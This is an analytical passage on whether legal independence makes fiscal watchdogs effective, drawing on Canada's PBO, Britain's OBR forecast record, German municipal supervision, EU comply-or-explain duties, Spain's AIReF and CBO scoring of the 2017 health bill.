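Casey measured impact mainly through news coverage in 2023. The number of articles mentioning the body on three leading national news sites made up 40 percent of the score, and its share of those sites' articles on fiscal topics made up another 40 percent. Google searches made up the remaining 20 percent. Independence and impact had a correlation of 0.4, so differences in one account for only about a sixth of the differences in the other. The range of a body's analysis and the strength of its communications each had a correlation of 0.6 with impact.

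Casey also sorted the 35 national institutions into four groups with similar profiles.

| Profile | Number | Examples | Independence | Range of analysis | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less independent, narrow analysis | 11 | Hungary, Sweden | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Independent, narrow analysis | 9 | Chile, France | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Independent, broad analysis, little coverage | 9 | Italy, South Korea | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
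| Independent, broad analysis, wide coverage | 6 | PBO, CBO, CPB, OBR | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Twenty-four of the bodies belong to groups with almost the same average independence, between 0.66 and 0.71, but average impact in those groups ranges from 0.04 to 0.59. The least independent group had almost no impact. This fits the idea that a body needs some independence to have an impact, but that more independence beyond that point adds little. The last group, led by the PBO, which tops the overall index, consists mostly of large bodies but includes the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, which had six staff in 2021.

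These are snapshots, so selection affects them as much as it does the regressions. Countries where the press follows public finances closely may also be those where politicians agree to set up a strong council. The impact score is relative to the most-covered body, which pushes most of the others towards zero. Most of the answers about independence came from senior officials of the bodies themselves. Casey warns against reading the index as a ranking or a measure of quality.

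The OECD's correlation of 0.4 is far below the 0.89 that Debrun and colleagues reported between legal independence and media impact. The gap is probably mainly because their IMF figure includes countries with no council, which have neither independence nor coverage. The OECD compares only existing bodies, so its figure is more relevant to a government deciding whether to give its analytic office more legal protection.

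## Before and after a change in the law

Comparing one body before and after a change in its law avoids many of the problems of comparing countries. The constitution, electoral system and press stay mostly the same, so they can't explain a difference between the two periods. But a reform often follows an election that brings in new ministers, and it may come with a new head or a larger budget. A pandemic or recession can also fall between the two periods. Parliaments also tend to rewrite a body's law after a bad spell, when some improvement was likely anyway.

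### Canada's budget office leaves the library

According to the OECD, when Canada's Parliament created the Parliamentary Budget Officer (PBO) in 2006, government forecasts kept underestimating surpluses, large programmes were running over budget, and members had little financial expertise to draw on. The act placed the PBO inside the Library of Parliament. Kevin Page, the first PBO, served from 2008 to 2013 and spent much of that time in dispute with the government and the Library.

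The most detailed criticism of this period is Gaspard's *Role of the Parliamentary Budget Officer* (2017), which she wrote at a think tank under Page's direction, so it is one party's account. She says that the Conservative government of the time limited the office's budget and then cut it, withheld information, and repeatedly challenged the office's mandate. The Librarian, who led the committee that recommended candidates for the post, could also cut the office's budget. The OECD lists the same kinds of problems with information, money, staff and relations with the Library, but does not assign blame.

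Ministers and officials disputed the mandate even though its wording was sound. Gaspard rated the original law against the OECD's principles on a scale from 0 to 4 and gave its mandate a 4.

The Liberal Party promised in its 2015 election platform to make the PBO "truly independent". It won the election, and the 2017 act followed.

| | Before 2017 | Since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Part of the Library of Parliament | Independent officer of Parliament |
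| Appointment | By the cabinet, on the recommendation of a committee led by the Librarian | By the cabinet, with the approval of both chambers |
| Term | Up to five years | Seven years |
| Right to information | Financial or economic data | Any information the mandate requires, with exceptions |
| Election proposals | No role | Costs them for parties on request |
| Annual budget | Less than half the present figure | CAD 7.87 million |
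| Staff | Probably fewer than 20 | About 40 |

Despite a promise of independence, the government's first draft would have taken away some freedoms the PBO had under the old law. The Speakers of the two chambers would have had to approve its work plan, it could have submitted reports only while Parliament was in session, and individual members would have had a narrower right to ask for cost estimates. Gaspard gave the draft 1 out of 4 for its mandate and 2 for independence, the same as the old law. Critics had to push for a stronger version. Ministers signalled that they would accept amendments, and the one-day publication rule in the current act applies whether or not Parliament is sitting.

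### Separating the law from the money

The new powers and the extra money arrived together, so comparing the office before and after the change cannot separate their effects. More staff alone could not have given the office a wider right to information, though, and some evidence suggests that this right matters. The OECD's *The work of the Canadian Parliamentary Budget Officer* notes that the Library of Parliament still prepares confidential costings for parties before an election is called, but has no legal power to obtain information, which limits how comprehensive its analyses can be.

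A statutory office also needs enough staff to use its legal powers. Even after its budget and staff had more than doubled, the PBO met its larger mandate only by working harder. Staff told the OECD that quiet periods had disappeared and that they had less time to maintain and improve their models. The old office, with half the staff, would presumably have had to turn work away.

The money may also be partly a result of the law, because the act removed the office from an institution whose head could cut its budget. If so, treating money as a rival explanation understates the law's effect.

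The effect of the change of government is harder to separate from that of the law. The ministers who passed the act had called for more scrutiny in their own platform, and departments may have become more cooperative from 2015, before the law changed. The OECD now describes their relations with the PBO as constructive, but it does not say when they improved. The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because the office published a record 73 short costing notes on its own initiative in 2020–21, when the government was launching programmes quickly and there was no federal budget. It has published about 15 a year since that surge ended.

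The OECD calls 2017 a "turning point" and describes the PBO today as credible and influential, a judgement based largely on documents and interviews. The PBO is at the top of the Fiscal Advocacy Index, but there is no score for the old office to compare it with.

The law also left old problems unsolved. The OECD still recommends better access to information, through changes in the law and written agreements with departments. It wants Parliament to provide for an interim officer when the post is vacant and to rule out reappointment, presumably because an officer hoping for a second term has a reason not to annoy the government.

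### The Treasury gives up the forecast

In Britain the main change was in who produced the official forecasts, and it came before the law changed. Until 2010 the forecasts were formally those of the chancellor, the finance minister. *Has the OBR experiment been worthwhile?* (Chote 2024), an essay by the first full-time chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), traces the long argument over whether to publish them. Chancellors started publishing forecasts in 1947, stopped in 1951, then restarted and stopped again. The Treasury has published them continuously since 1968, but Parliament did not require it to until 1975, and then only for the economy. The Treasury began publishing five-year projections of the public finances in 1980, without being legally required to, and the official forecasts have kept that medium-term focus.

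Publishing the Treasury's forecasts did not make them trusted. After Labour introduced fiscal rules in the late 1990s, outsiders commonly suspected that the Treasury started from the budget result it wanted and adjusted the forecast to produce it, according to *The OBR*, a submission from the Resolution Foundation think tank (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026).

George Osborne, the new Conservative chancellor, set up an interim OBR within days of taking office in May 2010. It published its first forecast that June, and the 2011 act followed.

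The act gave the OBR the right to see, at any reasonable time, government information that it reasonably needs, and to demand explanations from the officials who hold that information. The other main protection is the Treasury Committee's veto over appointments and dismissals. Osborne wanted the veto so that nobody could doubt the office's independence, according to the committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). But the committee cannot use it to make a chancellor nominate anyone, and the Treasury took more than six months to propose a new chair after the last one resigned in December 2025.

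In the Treasury Committee's *The OBR* (2026), a transcript of oral evidence, Richard Hughes, chair from 2020 to 2025, said that he and Chote, the other former chair, had each relied on the act at times, especially to get information. Chote put more weight on the office's role as the official forecaster. He said that bodies that only scrutinise a ministry's forecast tend to have more trouble getting data, whereas the Treasury has to deal with the OBR because the budget depends on its numbers. When Chote was chair, about 125 full-time equivalent staff in tax, welfare and other departments supplied material for each forecast.

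The OBR has a right to information, but it can't ask for what it doesn't know exists. *Chart of the week OBR forecast evaluation*, published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that the Treasury knew of £10 billion in spending pressures that it had not disclosed when the OBR prepared its March 2024 forecast. The OBR has since relied less on what departments tell it. Hughes said that it now has an explicit legal right to reject the government's departmental spending plans and use a more realistic figure.

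### Forecast errors since 2010

Change is easier to measure in Britain than in Canada, because the Treasury and the OBR both published forecasts that anyone can check against the results. The OBR must assess its own accuracy every year. In 2023 it also published a review comparing 27 forecasts it made over 13 years with those of outside forecasters and, according to its *Forecast evaluation report* (2023), with the Treasury's over the 20 years before 2010.

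Hughes, who commissioned the review, told the committee that the OBR had been more accurate and less biased than the Treasury over the first three years of its forecasts, but less accurate in years four and five. In a written answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, a minister said only that the OBR's forecasts for growth and borrowing had typically been more accurate than the Treasury's, leaving out years four and five, the weakest part of the record.

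The OBR's forecast errors are systematic. In its July 2025 evaluation, quoted by the financial news service MNI, the office said it had underestimated growth one year ahead by an average of 0.4 percentage points and overestimated it further out. Other British forecasters made similar mistakes. The OBR's medium-term borrowing forecasts have been too low.

Part of the error in the OBR's borrowing forecasts comes from its instructions. It must forecast on the basis of the government's stated policy, even if nobody expects the policy to last. Governments then tend to spend more than they had planned, so borrowing comes out higher than forecast. Chote calls this "a feature and not a bug". For example, the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) puts borrowing in the 2024–25 financial year at £152 billion, against the £87 billion that the office had forecast a year earlier, a gap of about 2 percent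 of GDP. Nearly all the error was in spending rather than tax revenue. The ICAEW attributed £25 billion of the gap to policy changes made after the forecast, including measures to cover undisclosed spending pressures. Higher interest rates and inflation explain much of the rest.

Other errors were the OBR's own. It kept expecting productivity to recover, and because higher productivity brings in more tax, it also overestimated revenue.

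Comparing the two records is difficult because the OBR and the Treasury forecast in different conditions. Hughes argued that the OBR had faced larger shocks, citing the financial crisis, the pandemic and the energy crisis. But the financial crisis began before the OBR existed, so it damaged the Treasury's record too. The results also depend on when the comparison is made. In an early edition of its *Forecast evaluation report*, the OBR described its borrowing forecasts as unusually accurate and some others as too optimistic. Conway, in *OBR*, a journalist's blog post from about that time, judged its growth forecasts considerably worse than the Treasury's over the previous 20 years. More than a decade of further data reversed that finding.

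Most of this evidence comes from the OBR itself. Its *External reviews* page reports that an outside review published in September 2020 also found that the office had reduced bias in official forecasts. Economists at the IFS, an independent research institute, put the average error in borrowing forecasts over 40 years at 1.8 percent of GDP. That figure combines the Treasury's forecasts with the OBR's, so it indicates the scale of the errors but can't be used to compare the two.

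Near-term forecasts probably became less biased, which fits what Frankel and Schreger found in the euro area. Money is unlikely to explain the improvement, since Chote recalled having only six macroeconomic forecasters. The 2011 act alone cannot explain it either, because the OBR had taken over the forecast before it had any legal protection. The act may have made the arrangement last, but forecast errors cannot measure that effect. It also did not guarantee a forecast with every budget, and the 2022 mini-budget came without one.

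### The critics' case

Critics on the left and the right point to the same weakness, the OBR's optimism about later years, but draw opposite conclusions from it.

Conservative Way Forward, a right-wing campaign group, quotes the OBR's own review to argue that its models overstate growth and understate borrowing. In *The OBR does not help control debt and deficits*, the former Conservative minister Redwood (2026) complains that debt has "trebled over the OBR period" and that the office works too closely with the Treasury. He wants it to be more independent and strong enough to help the government control the deficit.

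Keynesian critics think the OBR's optimistic forecasts made spending cuts look less harmful to the economy. Prime Economics' *George Osborne's Fiscal Targets* argues that the forecasts encouraged Osborne to set targets he could not reach, and counts more than 50 meetings between senior OBR and Treasury staff in each forecasting round. Public Finance's *What role should the OBR play in the fiscal process?* (2025) describes a long-running debate over whether the OBR underestimated the damage austerity did. The dispute is over fiscal multipliers, which measure how much a change in taxes or spending affects the economy. The OBR examined its multipliers in several reports between 2012 and 2017 and found limited evidence that they had been too low. In 2026 it reached a similar provisional conclusion about those it used for the October 2024 budget. An outside assessment would carry more weight than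 the OBR's review of its own work.

The errors matter more because governments have often set their fiscal targets for the fourth or fifth year, where the forecasts are least reliable. A chancellor can then borrow more now and promise to tighten later. The current target is due to move soon to the third year, for which the OBR's forecasts are more reliable.

Redwood's point about debt is weaker as a criticism of the OBR, which has no power over taxes or spending. Chote told peers that nobody can know what the debt would have been if the chancellor had kept control of the forecast (Lords Economic Affairs Committee, *The UK's fiscal framework*, 2025). He hoped that the OBR had led to slightly better decisions.

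The same problem undermines the strongest claim in the OBR's favour. Curtice and colleagues cite research finding that fiscal rules monitored by an independent institution cut government borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points, and calculate that this would save Britain £37 billion to £55 billion a year. But Britain already had fiscal rules before 2010, so part of any saving would be due to the rules rather than the OBR. The calculation also applies averages from other countries to Britain's entire debt, so it shows what an effect of that size would be worth but does not measure the OBR's actual effect.

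A better British test would compare the Treasury's forecast errors before 2010, and the OBR's afterwards, with those of private forecasters in the same period. Shocks that hit all forecasters would then largely cancel out.

### German towns that escaped supervision

Christofzik and Kessing (2018) had comparison groups of this kind in *Does Fiscal Oversight Matter?* They studied municipalities in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, where an accounting law suspended supervision for a few years.

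Each municipality there must submit its budget to a higher authority. If it cannot balance the budget, it must present a plan to balance it within four years. If the authority rejects the plan, it can forbid tax cuts and veto any spending that state or federal law does not require.

Between 2003 and 2009 every municipality had to change from recording cash payments to accrual accounting, which also counts costs such as the wear on buildings. The state feared that these newly visible costs would make some towns formally insolvent. It therefore let each one enter a reserve with no assets behind it in its opening accounts. These reserves averaged €395 per resident. A town could use its reserve to balance its budget on paper, and supervisors had to accept the result. The real deficit remained, and the town covered it with short-term loans. More than two-thirds of the municipalities that needed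 a plan the year before switching did not need one the year after.

Christofzik and Kessing focused on towns whose supervisors had rejected a plan in the two years before the town switched, because those had the most to gain. This group included about 110 of the roughly 377 municipalities in the main sample. Since towns switched in different years, they could compare those that had escaped supervision with similar ones still under it. They also used the neighbouring state of Hesse, which introduced the same accounting at about the same time but without the paper reserve.

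| Comparison | Extra short-term debt per resident |
|---|---|
| Towns that had switched against towns that had not, 2006–2009 switchers | €205 |
| The same, 2008 and 2009 switchers only | €242 |
| The same for all switchers, minus the change in Hesse | €179 |
| Total change from 2005 to 2009, against Hesse | €262 |

Christofzik and Kessing prefer these estimates. Using earlier years as the baseline for the last comparison gives €315 and €327. The restricted towns owed an average of €710 per resident in short-term debt in 2005, so even the lowest estimate is a rise of about a quarter.

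A simple before-and-after comparison can be misleading. In the model that combines the two states, short-term debt rose by about €296 per resident when financially weak towns in North Rhine-Westphalia switched, and by about €117 in Hesse, where supervision continued. Without the data from Hesse, a researcher would have attributed the whole €296 to the loss of supervision, although debt rose by about 40 percent as much where supervision stayed in place.

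Towns could choose when to switch, and some mayors may have timed it to spend freely before the local elections of August 2009. Christofzik and Kessing argue that the date depended mostly on administrative readiness, and they found no significant difference in debt trends between restricted towns before the switch. The comparison of total change from 2005 to 2009 avoids this problem because it does not depend on when a town switched, but it assumes that nothing else made debt in the two states diverge. There were also no records of which towns in Hesse were under supervision, so the researchers identified financially weak towns by their deficits.

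The extra borrowing paid for higher running costs, not tax cuts. Debt rose more where local elections were close, which fits the theory that politicians borrow to look good to voters.

The study tests the effect of supervision by authorities that could veto spending. A fiscal council provides analysis and can usually only persuade, so losing one would probably have a smaller effect, but the study does not show how much smaller.

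This case shows more about how governments weaken a legal check. The state left its supervision system in place but disabled it through a provision in an accounting reform, to ease the transition. A government could weaken an analytic body in a similar way, because it often controls the definitions the body uses to judge it. The Treasury Committee notes that successive British chancellors have rewritten the fiscal rules that the OBR checks, and the current debt target uses a broader measure that counts more of the government's assets.

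## Records of use: requests, citations and replies

Records of use reflect an analytic body's daily work more directly than deficits or forecast errors do, because they show who requested the analysis, who used it and whether the government replied. A law can require a body to accept requests and a government to reply, but it can't make politicians submit requests or journalists read the analysis.

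These records measure attention, which may not change any decision. They also depend on what a body can supply. An office that can finish only 90 cost estimates before an election will record at most 90, even if the parties want 200. The bodies themselves report most of the figures.

### Costings for politicians

When a party asks Canada's PBO to cost a campaign proposal, the office publishes the estimate only after the party confirms that it has announced the proposal. OECD figures cover the three elections since the 2017 law gave the office this task.

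| Election | Days available | Costings completed | Costings published | Share published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 120 | 200 | 115 | 58% |
| 2021 | 35 | 130 | 72 | 55% |
| 2025 | 35 | 92 | 60 | 65% |

Parties had much less time in 2021 and 2025, which were snap elections, so the fall from 200 to 92 doesn't necessarily reflect a loss of interest. The office completed about 12 costings a week in 2019, 26 in 2021 and 18 in 2025. The fairest comparison is between the two snap elections, and the total fell by 29 percent from the first to the second. Parties may have requested fewer costings or the office may have been able to complete fewer, and a count of completed requests doesn't show which.

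Over the three elections, 175 of the 422 completed costings stayed private. Parties may have dropped some of these proposals because the estimate was too high, which is the kind of influence a budget watchdog hopes for, and others for reasons unrelated to cost. Some of the people the OECD consulted pointed out that published costings can look like an endorsement of a whole platform when the office has costed only parts of it. A party chooses what to submit, so it can send in its cheap promises and hold back the expensive ones.

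Australia's parliamentary budget office completed around 1,100 costings in the 12 months before the May 2025 election, about 12 times the Canadian total for that year's election. The Australian figure covers a whole year, so the two are not strictly comparable, but confidentiality probably explains much of the gap. Australian parties and members can request a costing at any time in the parliamentary term and keep the result confidential, as they did for the vast majority of the 1,100. This service makes up at least two-thirds of the 25 analysts' work.

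Confidential costings are the heaviest recorded use of any body discussed here and the hardest to evaluate. The OECD believes parties now disclose more about the cost of their promises before an election than they did before the office existed, but it gives no counts. It also warns that a party could release a private estimate whenever it likes, with few controls on how it presents the figures.

Australian law also requires the office to publish, within 30 days of the end of the official election period, a report on what the parties' commitments would cost. A party that avoids the office before the vote will therefore have its promises costed anyway, though too late for that election's voters. The clause places no duty on the parties, but the OECD thinks it encourages them to engage earlier.

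The CPB also does costings only on request, and a Dutch party that submits its manifesto relies on the bureau's reputation rather than on a statute.

Between elections, Canada's PBO receives 11 to 48 research requests a year from members and committees. Most ask for help in understanding budget documents that are already public, and only a small share need enough analysis to justify a published report. The number of reports that began as parliamentary requests peaked in 2020, during the pandemic. The office has written criteria for deciding which requests to take but rarely applies them strictly, and it often accepts requests that fall outside its legal duties. Its workload therefore reflects both members' legal right to make requests and its own reluctance to refuse them.

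### What Canadian parliamentarians remember

In spring 2022 the PBO paid a consultancy, Earnscliffe Strategies, to interview 19 members of the House of Commons and 13 senators. *Stakeholder Consultations in regard to the Role of the Parliamentary Budget Officer* (2022) reports that 30 of the 32 were satisfied with the office's services and none were dissatisfied. Most could name particular reports they had used in their work, on subjects from shipbuilding to carbon pricing. One member said the government had painted a rosy picture of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline, and that the PBO's analysis had shown otherwise.

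The interviewers also asked about the 2017 law that took the office out of the Library of Parliament. Of the 32 people interviewed, two remembered the changes clearly, 20 remembered them vaguely and ten did not remember them at all. Those who remembered them said the changes had not affected their own work with the office. One member had thought the office independent enough under the Library but still considered it important to formalize that independence. After the interviewers described the changes that apply outside election periods, 24 of the 32 called them positive.

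Users of an analytic body seem to value its reports without knowing much about the statute behind them. The statute can still matter, because a wider right to information affects what the analysts can put in a report, but a reader would notice only that the report was better. Many of the 32 had also entered Parliament after 2017, so they had never dealt with the old office.

Opinion was more divided on election costings. More people wanted the office to continue them than to stop, but some feared the work would draw it into party politics and damage its reputation. A new legal task can therefore increase the use of a body's work while putting its reputation at risk.

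The interviews are weak evidence of influence. The office commissioned them, few people took part, and Earnscliffe describes the results as "directional only". They also cover politicians, whereas the economic theory of fiscal councils depends on voters. Testing that theory would take an experiment that showed randomly chosen voters the same campaign promise with and without a watchdog's verdict and compared how they judged the party.

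### Hearings and headlines

The European Commission's *The capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025) covers all 31 fiscal institutions then operating in the EU, based on their own answers. The median institution has 6.5 staff and a budget of about €900,000. Staffing ranges from about one full-time post in Germany to 67 in Spain.

Three-quarters of the institutions said that mainstream media had interviewed their heads regularly in 2024. Half had issued at least seven press releases, and a third had held no press conference. The interview figure measures uptake better than the press release count because it reflects journalists' interest rather than the institutions' own effort.

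Invitations from parliament are even better evidence of use. About a third of the institutions appeared before their parliaments at least four times in 2024, while a quarter received no invitation. Half answered no parliamentary questions that year.

Few EU countries legally oblige their parliament to hear the fiscal institution, but most parliaments do so anyway. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), a set of fact sheets on each institution, reports that the Czech parliament must hear its fiscal council, which attended two or three hearings in 2024. Cyprus has no formal procedure for consulting its council, yet the council attended more than six hearings that year, while Estonia's attended none. A legal duty may guarantee a minimum number of hearings without making parliament more interested in the council's work.

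Small bodies have trouble attracting attention, and a protected budget would not always help. Several institutions could not spend the money they had, often because civil service pay scales put off good candidates. Cyprus's council spent €316,000 of its €508,000 budget in 2024. The finance ministry has to approve the council's terms of employment, and the law caps its staff at six, so the statute limits what the council can produce.

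### Forecasts that governments have to use

A government can also use an analytic body's work without quoting or replying to it, by basing a budget on its forecast. Five institutions in the EU told the Commission that they produce the economic forecasts used in their governments' budget plans. Another 14 endorse the government's forecast, either themselves or through a linked committee.

Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau forecasts both the economy and the budget. The government must by law use the economic forecast, but it can replace the budget forecast with its own without explaining why. In practice, the government's budget figures differ little from the Bureau's. The legal obligation therefore seems to add little here, although ministers may take the Bureau's budget figures seriously partly because it is the official economic forecaster.

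Austrian law requires the government to base its budget on forecasts by the Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO), a non-profit association founded in 1927 and not created by statute. WIFO reports full access to government information under a written agreement. The Austrian Fiscal Advisory Council, a statutory body with a legal right to information, says it sometimes struggles to get internal data and uses informal channels instead. This fits Chote's experience at the OBR. A legal role in the budget may help a body get data from a ministry more than a legal right to information does.

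### Governments that must reply

Until recently, most EU countries applied the "comply or explain" rule only when they had broken a fiscal limit and had to correct their course. The fact sheets describe how the rule has worked. The table below covers eight of the 31 institutions, and its last column relies mostly on the institutions' own accounts.

| Institution | Duty on the government | What happened |
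|---|---|---|
| Austria, Fiscal Advisory Council | Its own commitment, not a law | Regular and meaningful replies, but in 2024 the reply took more than two months and drew little press interest |
| Bulgaria, Fiscal Council | Comply or explain | The government does not fully apply the rule |
| Cyprus, Fiscal Council | Legal duty | Replies to most reports, in 2024 within two weeks; quality varies, and the government follows only some recommendations |
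| Czechia, Fiscal Council | Legal duty for reports on fiscal rules, otherwise voluntary | Replies within two weeks by press release; quality varies |
| Estonia, Fiscal Council | Comply or explain | No exchange with the government in 2024 |
| Germany, Advisory Board to the Stability Council | Rules of procedure, not a law | No reaction to the board's comments on the fiscal framework as a whole |
| Greece, Hellenic Fiscal Council | Legal duty, narrow until 2025 and broad since | No reaction to any report so far |
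| Spain, fiscal authority (AIReF) | Legal duty for the reports named in its founding law | Replies to those reports |

The Austrian government has replied without being legally required to. The Greek government has a legal duty to reply and has not done so, but it may not have broken the law. Until 2025 the duty covered only opinions on triggering the procedure for correcting a breach, so it may seldom or never have applied. The duty is now wider, but the change is too recent to judge.

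Denmark and the Netherlands are the clearest cases of governments replying without legal pressure. The Commission says that their governments customarily answer the Danish Economic Councils and the CPB, which are much older than most EU fiscal institutions. It also found that a legal obligation does not guarantee a meaningful reply or much press coverage. These findings fit the view that age and reputation matter more than legal form, but governments may also have kept these bodies for so long because they were already inclined to listen.

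The law may have more effect on how quickly governments reply. The Cypriot and Czech governments, which must reply by law, did so within two weeks, while the Austrian government, which replied voluntarily, took more than two months. Three countries are too few to establish a pattern. A fixed calendar date, like the one in Britain's Climate Change Act, at least makes a late reply easy to spot.

A duty to reply can depend heavily on the body's mandate, so whoever defines the mandate can decide which criticisms need an answer. In Germany, for example, the federal and state governments monitor each other's budgets through the Stability Council, which has an advisory board of experts. The board regularly assesses the fiscal framework as a whole, but it reports that the Council has never reacted to these assessments, on the grounds that they were outside the board's mandate.

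### Spain's recommendations

AIReF is the largest stand-alone fiscal institution in the EU, and the duty to reply in its 2013 founding law is one of the best documented. According to a 2026 letter from AIReF to the finance ministry, a public authority that does not follow a recommendation must give its reasons and put AIReF's report in the official file on the decision. AIReF tracks the replies each quarter, so it is possible to see what they contained.

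In the third quarter of 2024, AIReF made nine new recommendations. According to the news site Crónica Económica, the government agreed to follow one in part, on the limit for spending growth, and rejected the others addressed to it, including one that asked for AIReF to get more information when it checks the government's forecasts. The national statistics office agreed to publish some of its figures earlier, but not all of those AIReF had listed.

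In the next quarter AIReF made five new recommendations. It sent one of them to more than one authority, so counting by recipient gives six: four to the finance ministry and two to local governments. Any "share of recommendations followed" depends on how recommendations are counted and on whether a partial promise counts as following one. Two quarters are also too short to give a reliable rate.

The government's reply in the fourth quarter sounded more cooperative. Crónica Económica reported that the government had committed itself to realistic and credible medium-term budget planning, as AIReF had recommended. But on 14 May 2026 AIReF again asked for a realistic and credible medium-term fiscal strategy, according to the finance ministry's follow-up document, *Seguimiento de las recomendaciones al informe de seguimiento 2026 del plan fiscal*. Two months later it repeated the request, which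 is listed first in the ministry's *Seguimiento de las recomendaciones al informe sobre la ejecución presupuestaria*. A tally of replies would have counted the 2024 answer as a success. The government may believe that it kept its promise, but the repeated requests show that AIReF, which is judging the response to its own advice, did not think so.

Other replies are hard to classify in any tally. In April 2025 AIReF asked the government to monitor spending during the year and coordinate with regional and local authorities to keep within the spending limit. The Ministerio de Hacienda replied in its *Seguimiento de las recomendaciones al informe sobre los presupuestos iniciales* with a single sentence saying that the government already complies. This meets a duty to reply but does not settle whether AIReF had found a real problem.

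When AIReF comments on a document that its founding law does not mention, it can issue only an opinion, and the government has no duty to comply or explain. In 2025 AIReF made recommendations on Spain's first yearly progress report under the new EU budget rules. The ministry opened its follow-up, *Seguimiento de las recomendaciones al informe de seguimiento del plan fiscal*, by noting that the 2013 law did not cover that report. EU legislators had created the report after Spain passed the law. A law that ties the duty to named documents will therefore lose coverage as budget procedures change, unless someone updates it.

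### The EU extends the duty

In April 2024 the EU amended its directive on national budget frameworks, partly to strengthen fiscal institutions. It now requires comply-or-explain rules and outside evaluations, and forbids the institutions to take instructions. Governments had until 31 December 2025 to write the changes into national law. The Commission says the aim is to better protect existing good practice by putting it into legislation.

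Grevesmühl (2025), in *Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Revised Legal Framework State of Play*, found that, as of May 2024, most countries already met some of the framework's provisions, but virtually all had to act on others, especially the newer ones. A year later, governments sent the Commission their plans, which it published in an interim *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). Belgium blamed delays on the time it took to form a government after the 2024 elections. Czechia intended to change its law only after its next election. Denmark thought existing law or practice already met many of the requirements.

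By the deadline, progress was still uneven. The EU IFI Network surveyed its members, the EU's fiscal institutions, in December 2025 and January 2026 (*European Fiscal Monitor*, 2026). Eleven were satisfied with their country's progress, 12 saw some but not enough, and two saw none. Four had played no part in drafting the changes. In April 2026 the European Fiscal Board's *Transposition of the revised national budgetary frameworks directive* (2026) found that some governments had made genuine efforts, while others had done the minimum or nothing yet. The Board, which advises the Commission, drew partly on the institutions' own views. The institutions stand to gain from stronger laws, so they are likely to judge progress strictly.

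Rewriting a law can also weaken the body it governs. Finland's national audit office has monitored the country's fiscal rules, and a draft law would change how this work is divided between the audit office and the Finnish Economic Policy Council. In its *Statement on the draft government proposal on the management of public finances* (2025), the EU IFI Network warned that the Council depends on the finance ministry for money and staff, although it considers the Council independent in practice. Finland could then meet an EU requirement for independent oversight by moving some of that oversight closer to the ministry.

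The new rules are too recent to show whether a legal duty improves the replies. The EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor Summer 2026* (2026) found that the formal procedures were working and that many institutions were doing more than the rules require. But the same warnings, above all about governments exceeding their spending limits, recurred without prompting the corrections the EU's framework is meant to trigger.

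## Case studies of single decisions

Close study of a single decision can show how an estimate changed a particular bill or budget, which counts of requests and replies can't. Three decisions are especially well documented: the attempt to repeal the US Affordable Care Act in 2017, the US tax and spending act of 2025, and Britain's "mini-budget" of September 2022. They are famous because politicians clashed with independent analysts or went around them, so they are a poor guide to the hundreds of routine estimates that few people outside a committee read.

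### How a score can stop a bill

The 1974 act that created the CBO also set budget rules for both chambers of Congress. By law, the office estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a committee approves. This estimate, or score, has procedural force only through points of order, which are objections that a bill or amendment breaks the chamber's rules. *Points of Order in the Congressional Budget Process* (Saturno and Lynch 2024), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, describes these objections.

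The rules matter most in reconciliation, a fast-track procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. Most other major bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. A score can remove part of a reconciliation bill in five steps:

1. Congress adopts a budget resolution, which tells certain committees how much their parts of the bill must save or may add to the deficit.
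2. The committees write their parts. The CBO estimates the effect of each one against a baseline, which is a projection of the budget without the bill.
3. A senator objects that a provision breaks a budget rule. The rule has no effect unless someone does this.
4. The presiding officer rules on the objection, normally on the advice of the parliamentarian, a non-partisan official who interprets the Senate's rules.
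5. If the objection succeeds, the provision comes out of the bill, unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule.

The most important of these rules is the Byrd rule, which dates from 1986. It bars provisions that do not change spending or revenue, and provisions that would increase deficits after the period the budget resolution covers, usually ten years. It also bars a committee that has missed its target from adding to the deficit.

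The law gives the majority more discretion than these steps imply. Under section 312 of the act, the Budget Committee's estimates determine whether a bill breaks a limit. The committee normally uses the CBO's figures, but the section does not mention the CBO. Congress did write the office into another section, which bars debate on a committee's bill until the committee has published a CBO statement on the direct cost of any duties the bill would impose on others, such as state governments. In the House of Representatives, the majority usually waives budget objections in the special rule it adopts for debating a bill.

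### The 2017 health bill

The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health law, expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It also subsidised private insurance and penalised most people who went without any. In March 2017 House Republicans proposed a bill to repeal much of it. The CBO and Congress's tax estimators estimated that the bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years and increase the number of uninsured people in 2026 by 24 million, from 28 million to 52 million.

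The CBO had to project how many people the 2017 Republican health care bill would leave uninsured because the cost of Medicaid and the subsidies depends on how many people use them. No budget rule required it to report that number as a result in its own right, but it published the projection alongside the savings. News coverage focused on the projection of 24 million. KFF Health News' *CBO Estimates That Millions Would Lose Health Insurance Coverage* collects headlines that lead with the figure, including those from CNBC, the Financial Times and Business Insider. Kelsey (2017) reported in *5 takeaways from the CBO's analysis of the Republican health care plan* that supporters of the bill had spent the previous week attacking the accuracy of the office's past estimates.

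House leaders cancelled a vote on the bill later that month, then passed an amended version on 4 May, before the CBO had scored it. The Senate, however, could not take up the bill without an updated score, the Speaker's spokeswoman told Snopes. According to Health Data Management's *House may need to vote again on bill to repeal ACA*, the provisions under each of two Senate committees had to save at least $1 billion, and the House would have had to fix the bill if either fell short. House leaders therefore held back the bill they had already passed, as KFF Health News' *After All That Turmoil, House May Have To Vote On Health Plan* (2017) reported. On 24 May the CBO put the savings at $119 billion, which was enough for the bill to qualify for the fast track, according to KFF Health News' *Senators Rush For Distance From CBO Report*.

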